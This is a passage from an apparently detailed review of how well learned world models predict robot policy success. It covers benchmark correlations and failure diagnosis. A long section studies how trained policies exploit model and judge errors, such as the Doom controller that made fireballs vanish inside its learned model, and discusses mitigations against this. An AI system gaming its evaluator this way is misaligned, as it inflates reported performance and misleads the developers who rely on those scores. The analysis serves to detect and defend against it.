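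OSCAR's average error with skeletons was even smaller, at 1.73 points, which is surprising because its judge, GPT-5, made many mistakes when Wu and Gao checked it on real videos. It recognised only 66% of successes and counted 10% of failures as successes. Even with perfect videos, a judge with those error rates would get a policy's success rate over 65 sessions wrong by at least three points on average. Either some of the mistakes cancelled out by luck, or GPT-5 was more accurate on OSCAR's videos than in the check.

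The average error can also be small when the model gets many individual outcomes wrong. If the robot succeeds in 30 of 90 sessions and the model shows success in a different 30, the error in the success rate is zero. Replay allows outcomes to be compared session by session, which is a much stricter test than comparing averages.

HF-WM had one closed-loop trial, in the LIBERO simulator. At each decision, the policy π0.5 generated four action chunks, HF-WM predicted the result of each, and a separate model selected the most promising one. The success rate over 90 tasks rose from 27.8% to 30.0%. That gain is modest for a model with a correlation of 0.983, although choosing between four similar chunks is a different task from ranking six policies.

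### How much six policies can show

The uncertainty in a correlation depends on the number of policies. A standard method converts r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of roughly 1/√(n − 3) for n policies. For HF-WM, r = 0.983 gives z = 2.38, and with six policies the standard error is 0.58. The 95% interval for z runs from about 1.25 to 3.51, which converts back to r between 0.85 and 0.998. The same calculation gives 0.94 to 0.998 for RoboWorld's eight policies, and 0.28 to 0.98 for OSCAR's seven with skeletons.

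OSCAR's interval is so wide that its true correlation could be anywhere from weak to excellent. HF-WM and RoboWorld clearly do much better than chance, but the difference between 0.989 and 0.983 doesn't show that one is better than the other. Running each policy more often makes its success rate more precise but doesn't add policies to the comparison.

These intervals also assume that the policies are a random sample of those a developer might want to test. Five of OSCAR's seven policies are variants of one design. RoboWorld, OSCAR and HF-WM all take their policies from RoboArena, and some policies appear in more than one of the tests, so the three results are not independent. An evaluator that works well for these policies may not work well for others.

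### Policies that are easy to rank

An evaluator's correlation depends heavily on how much the policies differ. Suppose the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of σ, the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of e, and chance in the real trials adds noise with a standard deviation of m. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true rates, the correlation is about

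r ≈ σ² / √[(σ² + e²)(σ² + m²)]

If e and m are both five points, r is 0.96 when the policies are widely spaced (σ = 25 points) and 0.50 when they are close together (σ = 5 points), even though the evaluator is equally accurate in both cases. In the Veo tests, for example, all five policies had low success rates with unfamiliar objects, and the Gemini Robotics Team found them harder to tell apart than in scenes with a new background or added toys.

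An evaluator can even get every close comparison wrong and still have a high correlation with real results. For example, three weak policies might succeed 10%, 15% and 20% of the time, and three strong ones 60%, 65% and 70%. If the evaluator predicts 20%, 15% and 10% for the weak policies and 70%, 65% and 60% for the strong ones, it reverses the order within each group, but Pearson's r is still 0.95. Spearman's correlation is only 0.54, while MMRV is 0.083, which looks good because the reversed policies have similar real success rates.

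WorldEval's test resembles this example, since DexVLA and π0 did well on the robot and OpenVLA did badly. The test is good evidence that the evaluator can distinguish a strong policy from a weak one. A developer choosing between two late checkpoints has a harder problem and needs results for pairs of policies only a few points apart.

### The choice of tasks

Developers can also raise agreement, without intending to, by testing on tasks that suit their model. Li, Zhu and colleagues chose WorldEval's five test tasks themselves, but they adapted three from an existing benchmark, RoboTwin, and took a fourth from earlier work on π0 and DexVLA. The average correlation of 0.942 comes from the three RoboTwin tasks. Interactive World Simulator needs a separate model for each task, so it can be compared with a real robot only on tasks for which somebody has already collected data.

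RoboWorld is less open to this objection. It took its starting scenes from RoboArena, an outside benchmark run at several institutions, and used every scene that had all three camera views. However, its world model had already trained on data from the same type of arm, in DROID. Wu and Gao were more selective, checking the drawn skeletons by hand and keeping only the 65 sessions in which the estimated camera position was good enough. That is a sensible way to test the world model itself, but developers with poorly calibrated cameras are likely to get worse results.

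Moving familiar tasks to new places seems to do little harm to the accuracy of the estimates. When Li, Zhu and colleagues moved three of their tasks from the laboratory to an office, a living room and a kitchen, r was 0.927 and MMRV was 0.047, almost the same as before. The biggest failure in these comparisons came from adding a little noise to OpenVLA's actions, which raised WorldGym's estimate of its success rate while the real rate collapsed. Real trials may therefore be more necessary for a new checkpoint that moves in unfamiliar ways than for a familiar checkpoint in a new kitchen.

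## Benchmark tests of agreement on success and failure

Developers test different world models with different policies and tasks, so the correlations they report cannot establish which model is the better evaluator. A benchmark makes this comparison possible by running several models on the same policies and tasks. Few benchmarks test whether a model's predictions are useful to a robot. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) catalogued 160 robot benchmarks in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* and found only four that turn predictions into executed actions.

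### The WorldArena benchmarks

One of the four, *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026), rated 14 video models on 16 measures of video quality and averaged these into one score. The score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, but only 0.360 with how often a robot succeeded when the model planned its actions. The second correlation is based on six models, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.91. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* also concludes that visual plausibility is a weak guide to usefulness for control.

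WorldArena tests policy evaluation separately. Shang and colleagues trained five versions of the VLA π0.5 on between 10% and 100% of the available data, then ran them in closed loop in two world models and in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator. Success rates in Ctrl-World correlated strongly with those in the simulator, and success rates in Cosmos-Predict2.5 correlated less strongly. Both world models consistently overestimated success. The policies were probably easy to rank, since the largest training set was ten times the size of the smallest.

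In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) added a test of world models as training environments. They trained policies by reinforcement learning inside seven world models and measured the policies' success in the RoboTwin simulator. On a bell-ringing task, success rose from 43.75% to 75.00% after training in the best world model, WoVR, compared with 87.30% after training in RoboTwin itself. On a bottle task, it rose from 55.08% to 70.70% after training in Ctrl-World, compared with 78.90% after training in RoboTwin. These are the best scores reached within the training budget, and a developer without a simulator would not know when to stop training to obtain them.

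Jin and colleagues found only a weak association overall between results in simulation and results on a real robot. Among six models used to plan a robot's actions, CogVideoX had the lowest success rate on RoboTwin's simulated bell task (16%) and the highest at wiping a real table (50%). However, the real tasks differed from the simulated ones and had only 10 to 20 trials per condition.

### WMBench and its scoring

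*GigaWorld-1*, published in July 2026, examines what makes a video model a good evaluator. Its benchmark, WMBench, pairs generated attempts with 2,989 real recordings of eight tasks. People controlled the robot in about half of the recordings, and policies controlled it in the rest. The 324,000 generated rollouts are short segments that join into roughly 11,000 to 16,000 full attempts. Annotators scored each full attempt from 0 to 3.

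- 3: the outcome is right and the video is accurate.
- 2: the outcome is right but the video has visible flaws.
- 1: the outcome is wrong but the video is stable.
- 0: the outcome is wrong and the video breaks down.

This scale rewards appearance as well as correct outcomes. A model that makes accurate-looking videos but gets half the outcomes wrong averages 2.0, the same as a model that gets every outcome right in flawed videos. As expected, measures of visual fidelity predicted the score best, with an average correlation of 0.78. Stable backgrounds and textures predicted lower scores (−0.45 and −0.42), because a video in which nothing moves has both.

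The paper also introduces a world model, GigaWorld-1, and reports a 14.9% improvement over Wan 2.2, one of the strongest general video models in its tests, on an average of six automatic video measures. This average does not measure agreement with real success rates, and one of the six measures, semantic alignment, had a correlation of only 0.11 with the annotators' scores.

Two of the paper's design recommendations are less well supported than they first appear. The first is about how the model receives actions. The table compares four kinds of input to a small version of Wan 2.1 by how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path.

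| Action input | Path accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.158 |
| Separate tokens that the network can consult (cross-attention) | 0.162 |
| Spatial features from an added control network (ControlNet) | 0.257 |
| Drawn gripper positions and ray maps, joined to the noisy video | 0.353 |

This supports drawing the action into the image, as GE-Sim 2.0 does. But the last version's scores match those of the finished small GigaWorld-1 to four decimal places, so its lead may come partly from that model's memory and extra training data.

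The second recommendation is to mix general videos of physical events into the robot data. Doing so raised the average quality score from 0.565 to 0.614, mostly because the score for texture stability rose, a measure the paper identifies as misleading. The average of the other six measures fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612.

*GigaWorld-1* compares generated and real success rates on four tasks. The new model's rates were closer to the real ones than those of three entries to a public challenge, which often overestimated success. However, the comparison is between tasks and parts of tasks, so it shows that the model's rates distinguish hard tasks from easy ones but does not establish that they distinguish good policies from bad.

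### WorldFailBench's three questions

In *WorldFailBench* (October 2026), Zhang, Tang and colleagues asked whether policies fail in the same way in a world model as in the reference environment. They ran policies in closed loop on 20 two-armed tasks in RoboTwin, ten one-armed tasks in LIBERO and two tasks on a real G1 humanoid. On RoboTwin they used five policies: three versions of π0.5 trained on different amounts of data, plus LingBot-VLA-v2 and FastWAM, which have other designs. Each policy made 50 attempts at each task, both in the simulator and in seven world models. The researchers also tested six of those world models on LIBERO and the G1.

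The benchmark measures agreement on three things besides the success rate.

- Failure type: did the policy choose the wrong object, step or order (a planning failure), or did it try the right step and botch it (an execution failure)?
- Failure stage: at which step, such as grasping or placing, did the attempt first go decisively wrong?
- Failure boundary: which small change to the scene makes a policy that usually succeeds start to fail?

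Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of each policy's attempts that end in each type of failure, and the share that fail at each stage. For each task, they correlate the reference and world-model rates across the policies, then average the correlations.

They also ran the policies in the simulator a second time from the same starting scenes and scored those attempts as if a world model had produced them. This rerun gives a realistic ceiling for the scores, because even a perfect copy of the simulator would not reproduce every chance event. The table shows the RoboTwin results. The last column is the average error, in percentage points, in the policies' rates of each type of failure.

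| Evaluator | Success-rate correlation | Failure-type correlation | Failure-stage correlation | Error in type rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator rerun | 0.942 | 0.814 | 0.903 | 6.1 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.402 | 0.052 | 15.9 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | 0.239 | −0.004 | 18.4 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.191 | 0.095 | 17.1 |
| A2World | 0.043 | 0.134 | −0.061 | 21.1 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.011 | 0.045 | 23.6 |
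| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | −0.083 | 0.023 | −0.046 | 33.5 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.102 | −0.123 | 22.4 |

With five policies and no true relationship, the correlation for a single task has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Averaging over 20 independent tasks reduces the standard deviation to 0.11, so average success-rate correlations between about −0.22 and 0.22 could easily be chance. By that standard, only DW05 clearly ranks policies better than guessing. GE-Sim 2.0, the best model in WorldOracle's replay test, is borderline, and DreamDojo tends to rank policies backwards.

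None of the models accurately predicted which policies fail at which stage. In one task, a robot arranges three blocks by size. In the simulator, FastWAM failed while grasping the small block in 66% of attempts and while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. Failures shifted from grasping to placing for all five policies, so a developer relying on DreamDojo would try to improve placing instead of grasping.

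Some predictions were far too pessimistic. In a LIBERO task that starts with picking up a can of soup, the three policies failed at that first grasp in 18% to 36% of attempts, but DreamDojo predicted failure in 98% to 100%. It had trained on expert demonstrations, so it is another model that learned from successes but still generated too many failures.

On the real G1, errors in the failure-type rates were smaller for some models, ranging from 9 to 24 points. A2World was the most accurate on sweeping up rubbish, and GE-Sim 2.0 was the most accurate on collecting clothes. Each task had only four policy versions and no rerun, so it is hard to say how much better a model could have done.

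### Small changes that cause failure

Zhang and colleagues looked for failure boundaries by moving, rotating or resizing one object in steps and running a policy ten times at each step. In each simulator, they kept 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured those rates again with fresh runs. The second measurement matters because some pairs chosen for a large gap will have had that gap partly by chance.

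In RoboTwin, the best model for each kind of change correctly predicted which of the two conditions was harder in 69% of cases for position, 59% for rotation and 76% for size. The simulator rerun was correct in 95% to 100% of cases. The models understated how large the change was in 400 of 420 comparisons.

In one simulated task, LingBot-VLA-v2 had to pick up and adjust a bottle. When the bottle's angle was changed from −60° to −80°, the policy's success rate in the simulator fell from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted that success would rise, and one predicted no change. The two best, A2World and GE-Sim 2.0, predicted a fall of only 20 points.

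The count of 400 in 420 partly reflects how the pairs were chosen, since a model cannot overstate a drop from 100% to 0% and has little room to overstate one from 90% to 10%. But the errors were also large. Even the best model for each kind of change misjudged the difference in success by 46 to 50 points on average, compared with 2 points or less for the rerun.

On LIBERO, no model predicted the direction of change in success correctly more than 17.5% of the time. The measure counts a tie as wrong, so these low scores don't mean that the models usually predicted the opposite direction. For example, when a book was turned by another 10°, actual success in the simulator fell from 100% to 70%, while three models predicted 0% in both positions.

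### Why some correlations are near 0.98 and others near zero

HF-WM and RoboWorld reported far higher correlations than any in WorldFailBench. The tests differ in several ways at once.

| | HF-WM | RoboWorld | WorldArena | WorldFailBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Replay | Closed loop | Closed loop | Closed loop |
| Reference | Real robots | Real robots | Simulator | Simulator |
| Policies | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
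| World model | Developers' own | Developers' own | Adapted | Adapted |
| Correlation | 0.983 | 0.989 | Strong for Ctrl-World | −0.307 to 0.597 |

Zhang and colleagues collected enough data to rule out two explanations for the low values. Chance in the simulator cannot account for them, because the rerun used the same policies and number of attempts and reached a correlation of 0.942. The policies also differed enough to rank. If random noise was the rerun's only error, that correlation means the policies' success rates varied about four times as much as the noise did.

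The judging doesn't seem to be at fault either. Two AI models judged the videos, and an expert settled their disagreements. The verdicts matched the simulator's records for 99.8% of a sample of simulator videos, though generated videos may be harder to judge. The time limit also made little difference, as only 17 of 3,500 failed rollouts succeeded when the researchers extended them.

How the correlation is calculated could explain much of the gap. HF-WM and RoboWorld give each policy one score across many tasks, so errors that favour a policy on one task can cancel errors that hurt it on another. WorldFailBench calculates a correlation within each task and then averages the correlations, so errors can't cancel across tasks. Under the formula for how policy spread affects r, DW05's value of 0.597 corresponds to an error variance within a task of about 1.6 times the variance between policies.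 If those errors were independent across 20 tasks, and the gaps between policies were the same in every task, averaging each policy's scores before calculating the correlation would divide the error variance by 20 and raise r to about 0.96. The same calculation for Ctrl-World gives 0.63.

WorldFailBench does not report correlations between the policies' average scores, so this is only a calculation. Both assumptions are also optimistic. A world model that is inaccurate for one policy's style of movement will probably be inaccurate for it in many tasks, and averaging won't remove that error. Averaging also can't help a model such as DreamDojo, whose correlation is negative before averaging.

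*ProWorld* and *H2RBench* pool policy–task pairs, which can also raise a correlation because it then partly reflects how well a world model predicts which tasks are easier.

RoboWorld shows that closed-loop evaluation does not by itself produce low correlations. Closed-loop evaluation may still be harder than replay, but no test here runs the same world models and policies both ways, so the size of any effect is unknown.

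The closest comparison between the benchmarks is Ctrl-World, which did well in WorldArena but scored only 0.173 in WorldFailBench, although both adapted it to RoboTwin and ran it in closed loop. WorldArena's policies were all versions of π0.5 with very different amounts of training, whereas WorldFailBench also included two other designs. Ranking versions of one policy in a world model may be easier than ranking different designs, because the versions tend to move in similar ways. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and judges.

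The way developers adapt a model probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues trained every model for 60,000 steps on the same expert demonstrations and gave the policies a single camera view. RoboWorld generates three views, and its developers designed its training for long rollouts. The best evidence that training affects the ranking is that the AFFECT loss raised DreamDojo's correlation with a real robot without changing the data. But GE-Sim 2.0 reached only 0.260, even though it was built for closed-loop simulation.

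### What ranking, diagnosis and robustness testing require

To find the best overall policy, a developer needs a world model whose average scores rank policies correctly. Errors on individual tasks matter less if there are many tasks and the errors differ between them. RoboWorld is good evidence that ranking policies by average score can work. Choosing a checkpoint for one task is harder, and requires a high correlation within that task among policies as similar as the ones being compared.

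A world model can help diagnose a policy's weaknesses only if it reproduces the type and stage of the policy's failures. DW05 had by far the highest success-rate correlation but could not show which policies failed at which stage. Planning failures may be somewhat easier to reproduce than execution failures. Averaged over the seven models, the correlation was 0.19 for planning failures and 0.07 for execution failures. This fits the earlier observation that world models can often show a policy reaching for the wrong object. But the difference is small, and developers should check any diagnosis against videos of real attempts.

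Finding the limits of a policy's robustness is the most demanding use, because the model has to predict how much a shift of a few centimetres or degrees will change the success rate. The Veo tests do not show that a model can do this, because they compared only broad kinds of change. A model could rank those correctly and still miss the angle at which a policy can no longer pick up a bottle. For now, a developer who needs that angle has to find it on a robot or in a physics simulator.

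## Policies that exploit the model's errors

A world model that scores one policy accurately can give misleading scores once developers use it to select or train policies. Suppose a robot can grasp a block around the middle or at the edge. The middle grasp works 60% of the time, both on the robot and in the model. The edge grasp works 10% of the time on the robot but 90% of the time in the model, because the model's training data contains few such grasps. A policy that tries the edge in 5% of its attempts succeeds 57.5% of the time on the robot and 61.5% of the time in the model, so the model looks like a good evaluator. If a developer then trains the policy to raise its score in the same model, the policy will learn to use the edge grasp every time. Its score will rise to 90%, while its success rate on the robot will fall to 10%.

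Model exploitation means scoring well by reaching states where the model is wrong in the policy's favour. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition based on rankings. Let J(π) be a policy's real value and Ĵ(π) its value in the model. The model is exploitable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

Adding policies to the set can create more such pairs but cannot remove any. If the set contains every possible policy, including those that change their behaviour over time, the paper proves that a model must have such a pair unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. A small set may contain none, but the paper identifies no general condition that guarantees this. The proof shows only that such a pair exists. Whether a developer ends up with the worse policy depends on how hard the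 developer searches for a high score.

### Choosing among checkpoints

Scoring one finished policy involves no search over policies, so it does not select for policies that exploit the model's errors. The score may still be wrong, and optimism bias makes it more likely to be too high.

Picking the checkpoint that scores best in the world model favours checkpoints whose scores are too high. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60%, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard deviations, so the top score, which the developer would report, is expected to be 60 + 1.87 × 5 = 69.3%. With five checkpoints the expected top score is about 66%, and with 100 it is about 73%.

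The remedy for this selection bias depends on what causes the 5-point errors. With 96 rollouts per checkpoint, chance alone produces errors of that size. If chance is the cause, running the winner again in the same model would give an expected score of 60%. But if the model's errors consistently favor the way this checkpoint moves, the second score will also be about 69%.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score can still be worthwhile when the checkpoints really differ, even though the winner's score is likely to be too high. If their true rates also have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's expected score is 73.2% and its expected true rate is 66.6%. That true rate is 6.6 points better than a random choice would give, compared with a gain of 9.3 points from choosing with a perfect evaluator.

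### Training inside the model

Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring policies much more extensively than checkpoint selection does. In the main robot experiment in *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the policy went through 50 updates with 512 generated rollouts each, or 25,600 in total. Each update also moves the policy toward whatever scored well, so the search does not depend on a checkpoint scoring well by chance.

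Many of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works as follows.

1. The policy makes a group of attempts, often eight, from the same starting frame in the world model. Random variation makes the attempts differ.
2. A judge gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The program calculates each attempt's advantage, A = (R − R̄)/s, where R̄ is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation.
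4. It makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the others less likely.

Suppose all eight attempts would miss the block on a real robot, but in one of them the model shows the block sticking to the gripper. That attempt has an advantage of about 2.5, and the other seven have −0.35 each. The update therefore teaches the policy to repeat a miss that the model showed as a success.

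As the policy changes, it visits different states. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* points out that errors then compound along trajectories the policy chooses.

A policy can exploit the judge in the same way. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on a nut-assembly task using only the verdicts of a vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never solved the task.

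### The agent that put out fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early case of a policy exploiting errors in a learned model of a video game. In the game, based on *Doom*, the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played by a random policy and trained a network to predict the next compressed image and whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside this model. In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing during some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case,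 notes that nothing in the real game works like this.

The controller also received the model's internal memory, which a player would not see, and this gave it more to manipulate. A policy that runs in a video model usually receives only generated images and joint readings.

To make the errors harder to exploit, Ha and Schmidhuber varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its predictions are. They trained a controller at each setting and tested it in the real game.

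| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy | – | 210 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did slightly worse than random play in the real game. Across the five controllers, the correlation between model score and real score is −0.91, although each controller's model score comes from a model with a different temperature.

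At a temperature of 0.10, the model always predicted the most likely continuation, in which no monster fires, so the controller could survive with almost any behaviour and did not need to find an exploit. Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back and made any single exploit less reliable, but raising it too far made the game too hard to learn from. Scores inside the model fell with each increase in temperature, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to test controllers in the real game to find the best setting.

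### Penalties for uncertain predictions

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, so it has no real environment in which to catch exploitation. Two methods from 2020 make the policy avoid states where the model is likely to be wrong. Yu, Thomas and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward in MOPO:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u estimates the model's uncertainty about taking action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOPO trains several copies of the model, each predicting a range of next states, and bases u on the widest range. In the block example, a penalty of 0.5 would lower the edge grasp's value from 0.9 to 0.4, below the middle grasp's 0.6. If the penalty is always at least as large as the effect of the model's error, a policy's penalised value cannot exceed its real value.

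MOReL, by Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, ends a rollout with a large negative reward if the copies of the model disagree by more than a set amount. This resembles how Kearns and Singh's algorithm treats unfamiliar states.

Both methods fail if the copies all make the same wrong prediction with high confidence, which can easily happen when they are trained on the same recordings. Too large a λ also discourages the policy from doing anything that is not in the recordings. Training several copies takes a lot of compute when each has billions of parameters.

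*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one video model and trains a separate network to estimate how unreliable each eight-frame chunk is. To make the training data, they generate video for recorded actions and compare it with the real recording on image features, depth and motion, then add a fourth score for image quality. The network learns to predict the combined score, H, from the generated chunk and its actions, without the real recording. On 50 chunks labelled by people, the network scored a hallucinated chunk higher than a sound one 94% of the time. Using image quality alone did so 31% of the time, which is worse than chance.

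The policy's reward then becomes

R̂ = (1 − αH)·R

This is a weaker correction than MOPO's. With α = 0.3, the setting used for the main results, a false success keeps at least 70% of its reward, while a correctly identified failure still gets nothing. The advantage formula can also cancel the penalty, which works only when it penalizes one apparent success more than another. If a group contains a single success and it is false, multiplying its reward by 0.7 reduces the numerator and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantage stays at about 2.5.

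Chen and colleagues got mixed results when they trained OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, with and without the penalty. After 200 training steps, the penalty had raised success from 69.2% to 77.2% on LIBERO's Spatial tasks and from 49.6% to 52.2% on its Object tasks, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% on its Goal tasks. With α = 1, success on the Goal tasks was 66.2%. But a developer needs a trusted environment to test which value of α is best for each set of tasks, just as Ha and Schmidhuber needed one to compare temperatures.

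### Retraining on the new policy's rollouts

Another approach is to let the policy find the model's errors, then correct them with real data. *World-VLA-Loop* does this for a robot that has to push a cube into a dustpan. After one round of training in the world model, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube, because the model did not accurately predict the effect of that movement. The paper reports that the model shows the right outcome for 84% of recorded cube pushes, so a policy could still exploit errors like those in the other 16%.

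The researchers ran the new policy on the robot, added its successes and failures to the world model's training data, and retrained the policy from its original version. Success at pushing the cube rose from 26.7% before any reinforcement learning to 40.0% after the first round and 53.3% after the second. On a task with a cup, it rose from 13.3% to 36.7% and then 50.0%. Each figure comes from 30 attempts. The total gain is too big to be chance, but the second round's gain, from 23 to 31 successes in 60 attempts across both tasks, could be.

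The world model's first training set included near misses. Without them, the final generated image showed the right outcome in 54% to 66% of cases on three tasks, compared with 90% to 92% with them.

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) look for exploits on purpose. They train policies that earn unrealistically high rewards in the model, run them on the real robot and use the recordings to correct the model. Seven rounds of this supplied 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of training data for a task in which a G1 humanoid lifts a box by its handle. Their policies learn from scratch, without demonstrations, so they may have more freedom to find errors than a VLA that already does the task fairly well. The drawback is that the developers have to run the robot with policies they expect to misbehave.

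Retraining also adds data, which might help regardless of which policy produced it. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training two world models on 2,500 simulator rollouts each. All of the first model's rollouts came from the original policy, while 1,000 of the second model's came from the policy after its first stage of training. The table shows the success rates of the final policies on two LIBERO task sets. "Key frames" means that some generated rollouts started partway through the task.

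| Rollouts used to train the world model | Key frames | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | – | 63.6% | 36.4% |
| 1,500 from the original policy | Yes | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| 2,500 from the original policy | Yes | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| 1,500 from the original policy, 1,000 from the new one | No | 81.6% | 77.8% |
| 1,500 from the original policy, 1,000 from the new one | Yes | 84.2% | 80.8% |

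Another 1,000 rollouts from the original policy raised the average by 1.7 points, while 1,000 from the new policy raised it by 6.7. The new policy's data helped more because it showed the states that the policy now reached. Jiang and colleagues also plotted success during training. Before the update, success in the world model could keep rising while success in the simulator lagged behind, but the two curves agreed better afterward.

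The table also shows that policies improved despite exploitation. Training in the world model that Jiang and colleagues never updated raised average success from 50.0% to 75.8%, most of the total gain. These policies began with demonstrations and trained for a limited time, so they may not have moved far enough from the data to reach the model's worst errors.

### Starting closer to the decisive moment

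Errors accumulate in a long generated rollout, so WoVR starts some rollouts from key frames, real images recorded just before the point where the policy usually fails. The model receives the first frame of the attempt and the four frames before that point, and generates only what follows. In the table, this adds 2.8 points on average, which is small enough that it could be due to differences between training runs.

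WoVR+ extends the idea to longer tasks. Its main example, packing a phone, takes about 70 seconds and has four stages: positioning the box, placing the phone in it, turning and handing over the lid, and closing the box. When the world model replayed recorded attempts from the beginning, it increasingly overestimated completion rates at the later stages. Starting each stage from real images brought its estimates closer to the real rates.

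The researchers then trained policies in several ways and tested each 20 times on the robot, always from the beginning of the task.

| Training in the world model | Final stage, when reached | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 7 | 30% |
| Full rollouts, one reward at the end | 10 of 11 | 50% |
| Full rollouts, a reward for each stage | 11 of 16 | 55% |
| Starts from key frames only | 10 of 10 | 50% |
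| Starts at each stage, in proportion to how often full rollouts reach it | 4 of 18 | 20% |
| Starts at each stage equally often | 15 of 16 | 75% |

Shorter rollouts did not help by themselves. The last two methods both avoid long generated sequences, but one did worse than no training because it gave the policy too little practice at closing the box. The best method's lead over full rollouts with stage rewards, 15 successes to 11, is also small enough to be due to chance.

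WoVR+ also changes how the policy explores. Adding separate random noise to each command makes the arm jitter, which the world model predicts poorly. WoVR+ instead uses the same noise for a whole chunk of commands, which produces smoother variations. After 50 updates, this raised success at picking up a bottle in the simulator from 77% to 93%. Smoother exploration might help even in a perfect simulator, so fewer model errors may not explain all of the improvement.

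Real-robot results for these methods are encouraging. "Attempts" is the number for each policy, and "before" is the policy trained only on demonstrations.

| Method | Robot tasks | Attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-VLA-Loop, two rounds | Two, one arm | 60 | 20.0% | 51.7% |
| WoVR | Three, Franka arm | 90 | 51.1% | 80.0% |
| WoVR | Three, Piper arm | 90 | 15.5% | 28.9% |
| WoVR+ | Six, one or two arms | 120 | 39.2% | 55.8% |
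| HaWMPO | Two, G1 humanoid | 40 | 67.5% | 80.0% |

HaWMPO's gain is the only one in the table that could easily be due to chance. WoVR+ collected no new robot data during reinforcement learning on its six tasks, so a world model can improve a policy without being updated on new robot data. The model's score for the improved policy may still be unreliable, because a policy can learn useful habits and an exploit in the same training run.

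### Testing in the model used for training

Once a developer has trained a policy in a world model, a high score in that model is weak evidence of real-world performance, because training selected the policy for that score. New starting frames and more rollouts in the same model will not expose an error that the policy has learned to use. For its real-robot tasks, World-VLA-Loop plots success inside the world model rising during training. Those curves show that training raises the score it optimizes, but the evidence that the policy improved comes from the 30 robot attempts per task before and after training.

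A world model that predicts success rates before reinforcement learning may not predict them afterward, because the trained policies move differently. WoVR+ found a correlation of 0.97 between success in its world model and on the robot, using three tasks with two policies each, but made that comparison before reinforcement learning. The paper does not report whether the world model still predicts success rates for the trained policies.

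Updating the world model with the new policy's rollouts makes it a better test of that policy, but the next round of policy training starts to favor behavior that exploits the remaining errors.

A developer could instead keep a second world model that plays no part in training or in choosing checkpoints. Testing the chosen policy in this model would remove the effects of lucky rollouts and of errors peculiar to the first model. If a different judge scored the rollouts, the test would also catch policies that had learned to exploit the first judge's errors.

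It would not remove errors that both models share. Return to the 20 checkpoints with a true success rate of 60%, and suppose that each model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of ρ with the other's. The first model gives its favourite checkpoint an expected score of 69.3%. The second model's expected score for the same checkpoint is

60 + 9.3ρ

If the errors are unrelated, the second model gives 60% and exposes the bias. If ρ is 0.8, it gives 67.5%, and the developer may take the close agreement as confirmation.

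Shared training data could make ρ high. If neither model has seen a gripper catch the edge of a block, both may wrongly show the block rising. Two laboratories' models can also start from the same video generator, even if their robot recordings differ. WoVR, WoVR+ and HaWMPO all built their world models from Wan 2.2. A held-out evaluator is therefore more useful if it was trained on other policies' failures and started from a different generator. It also has to stay out of policy selection, because a developer who runs it after every training run and keeps the version it scores highest is selecting for its errors too.

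Trials on a real robot do not share the model's errors, so even a few can expose a severe exploit. If the model predicts a 90% success rate and the robot succeeds in two of 20 attempts, the gap is clear without further statistics. The milder bias from choosing among checkpoints is harder to detect, because 20 attempts are too few to distinguish a 69% success rate from 60%.

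## Predicting collisions, breakage and spills

A learned evaluator would be most useful for safety tests, because a policy that drives the gripper into someone's hand should be caught before it runs on hardware. But world models have the least data about accidents, since demonstrations rarely include a collision or a dropped object. Breakage can also depend on forces that a camera doesn't record, so a gripper that holds a wine glass gently can look the same as one that is about to crush it.

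### Veo's safety tests

The Gemini Robotics Team also used its video model for red teaming, which means deliberately searching for unsafe behaviour. The search works as follows.

1. The team generates scenarios for the robot's table, each consisting of an image and a user's request.
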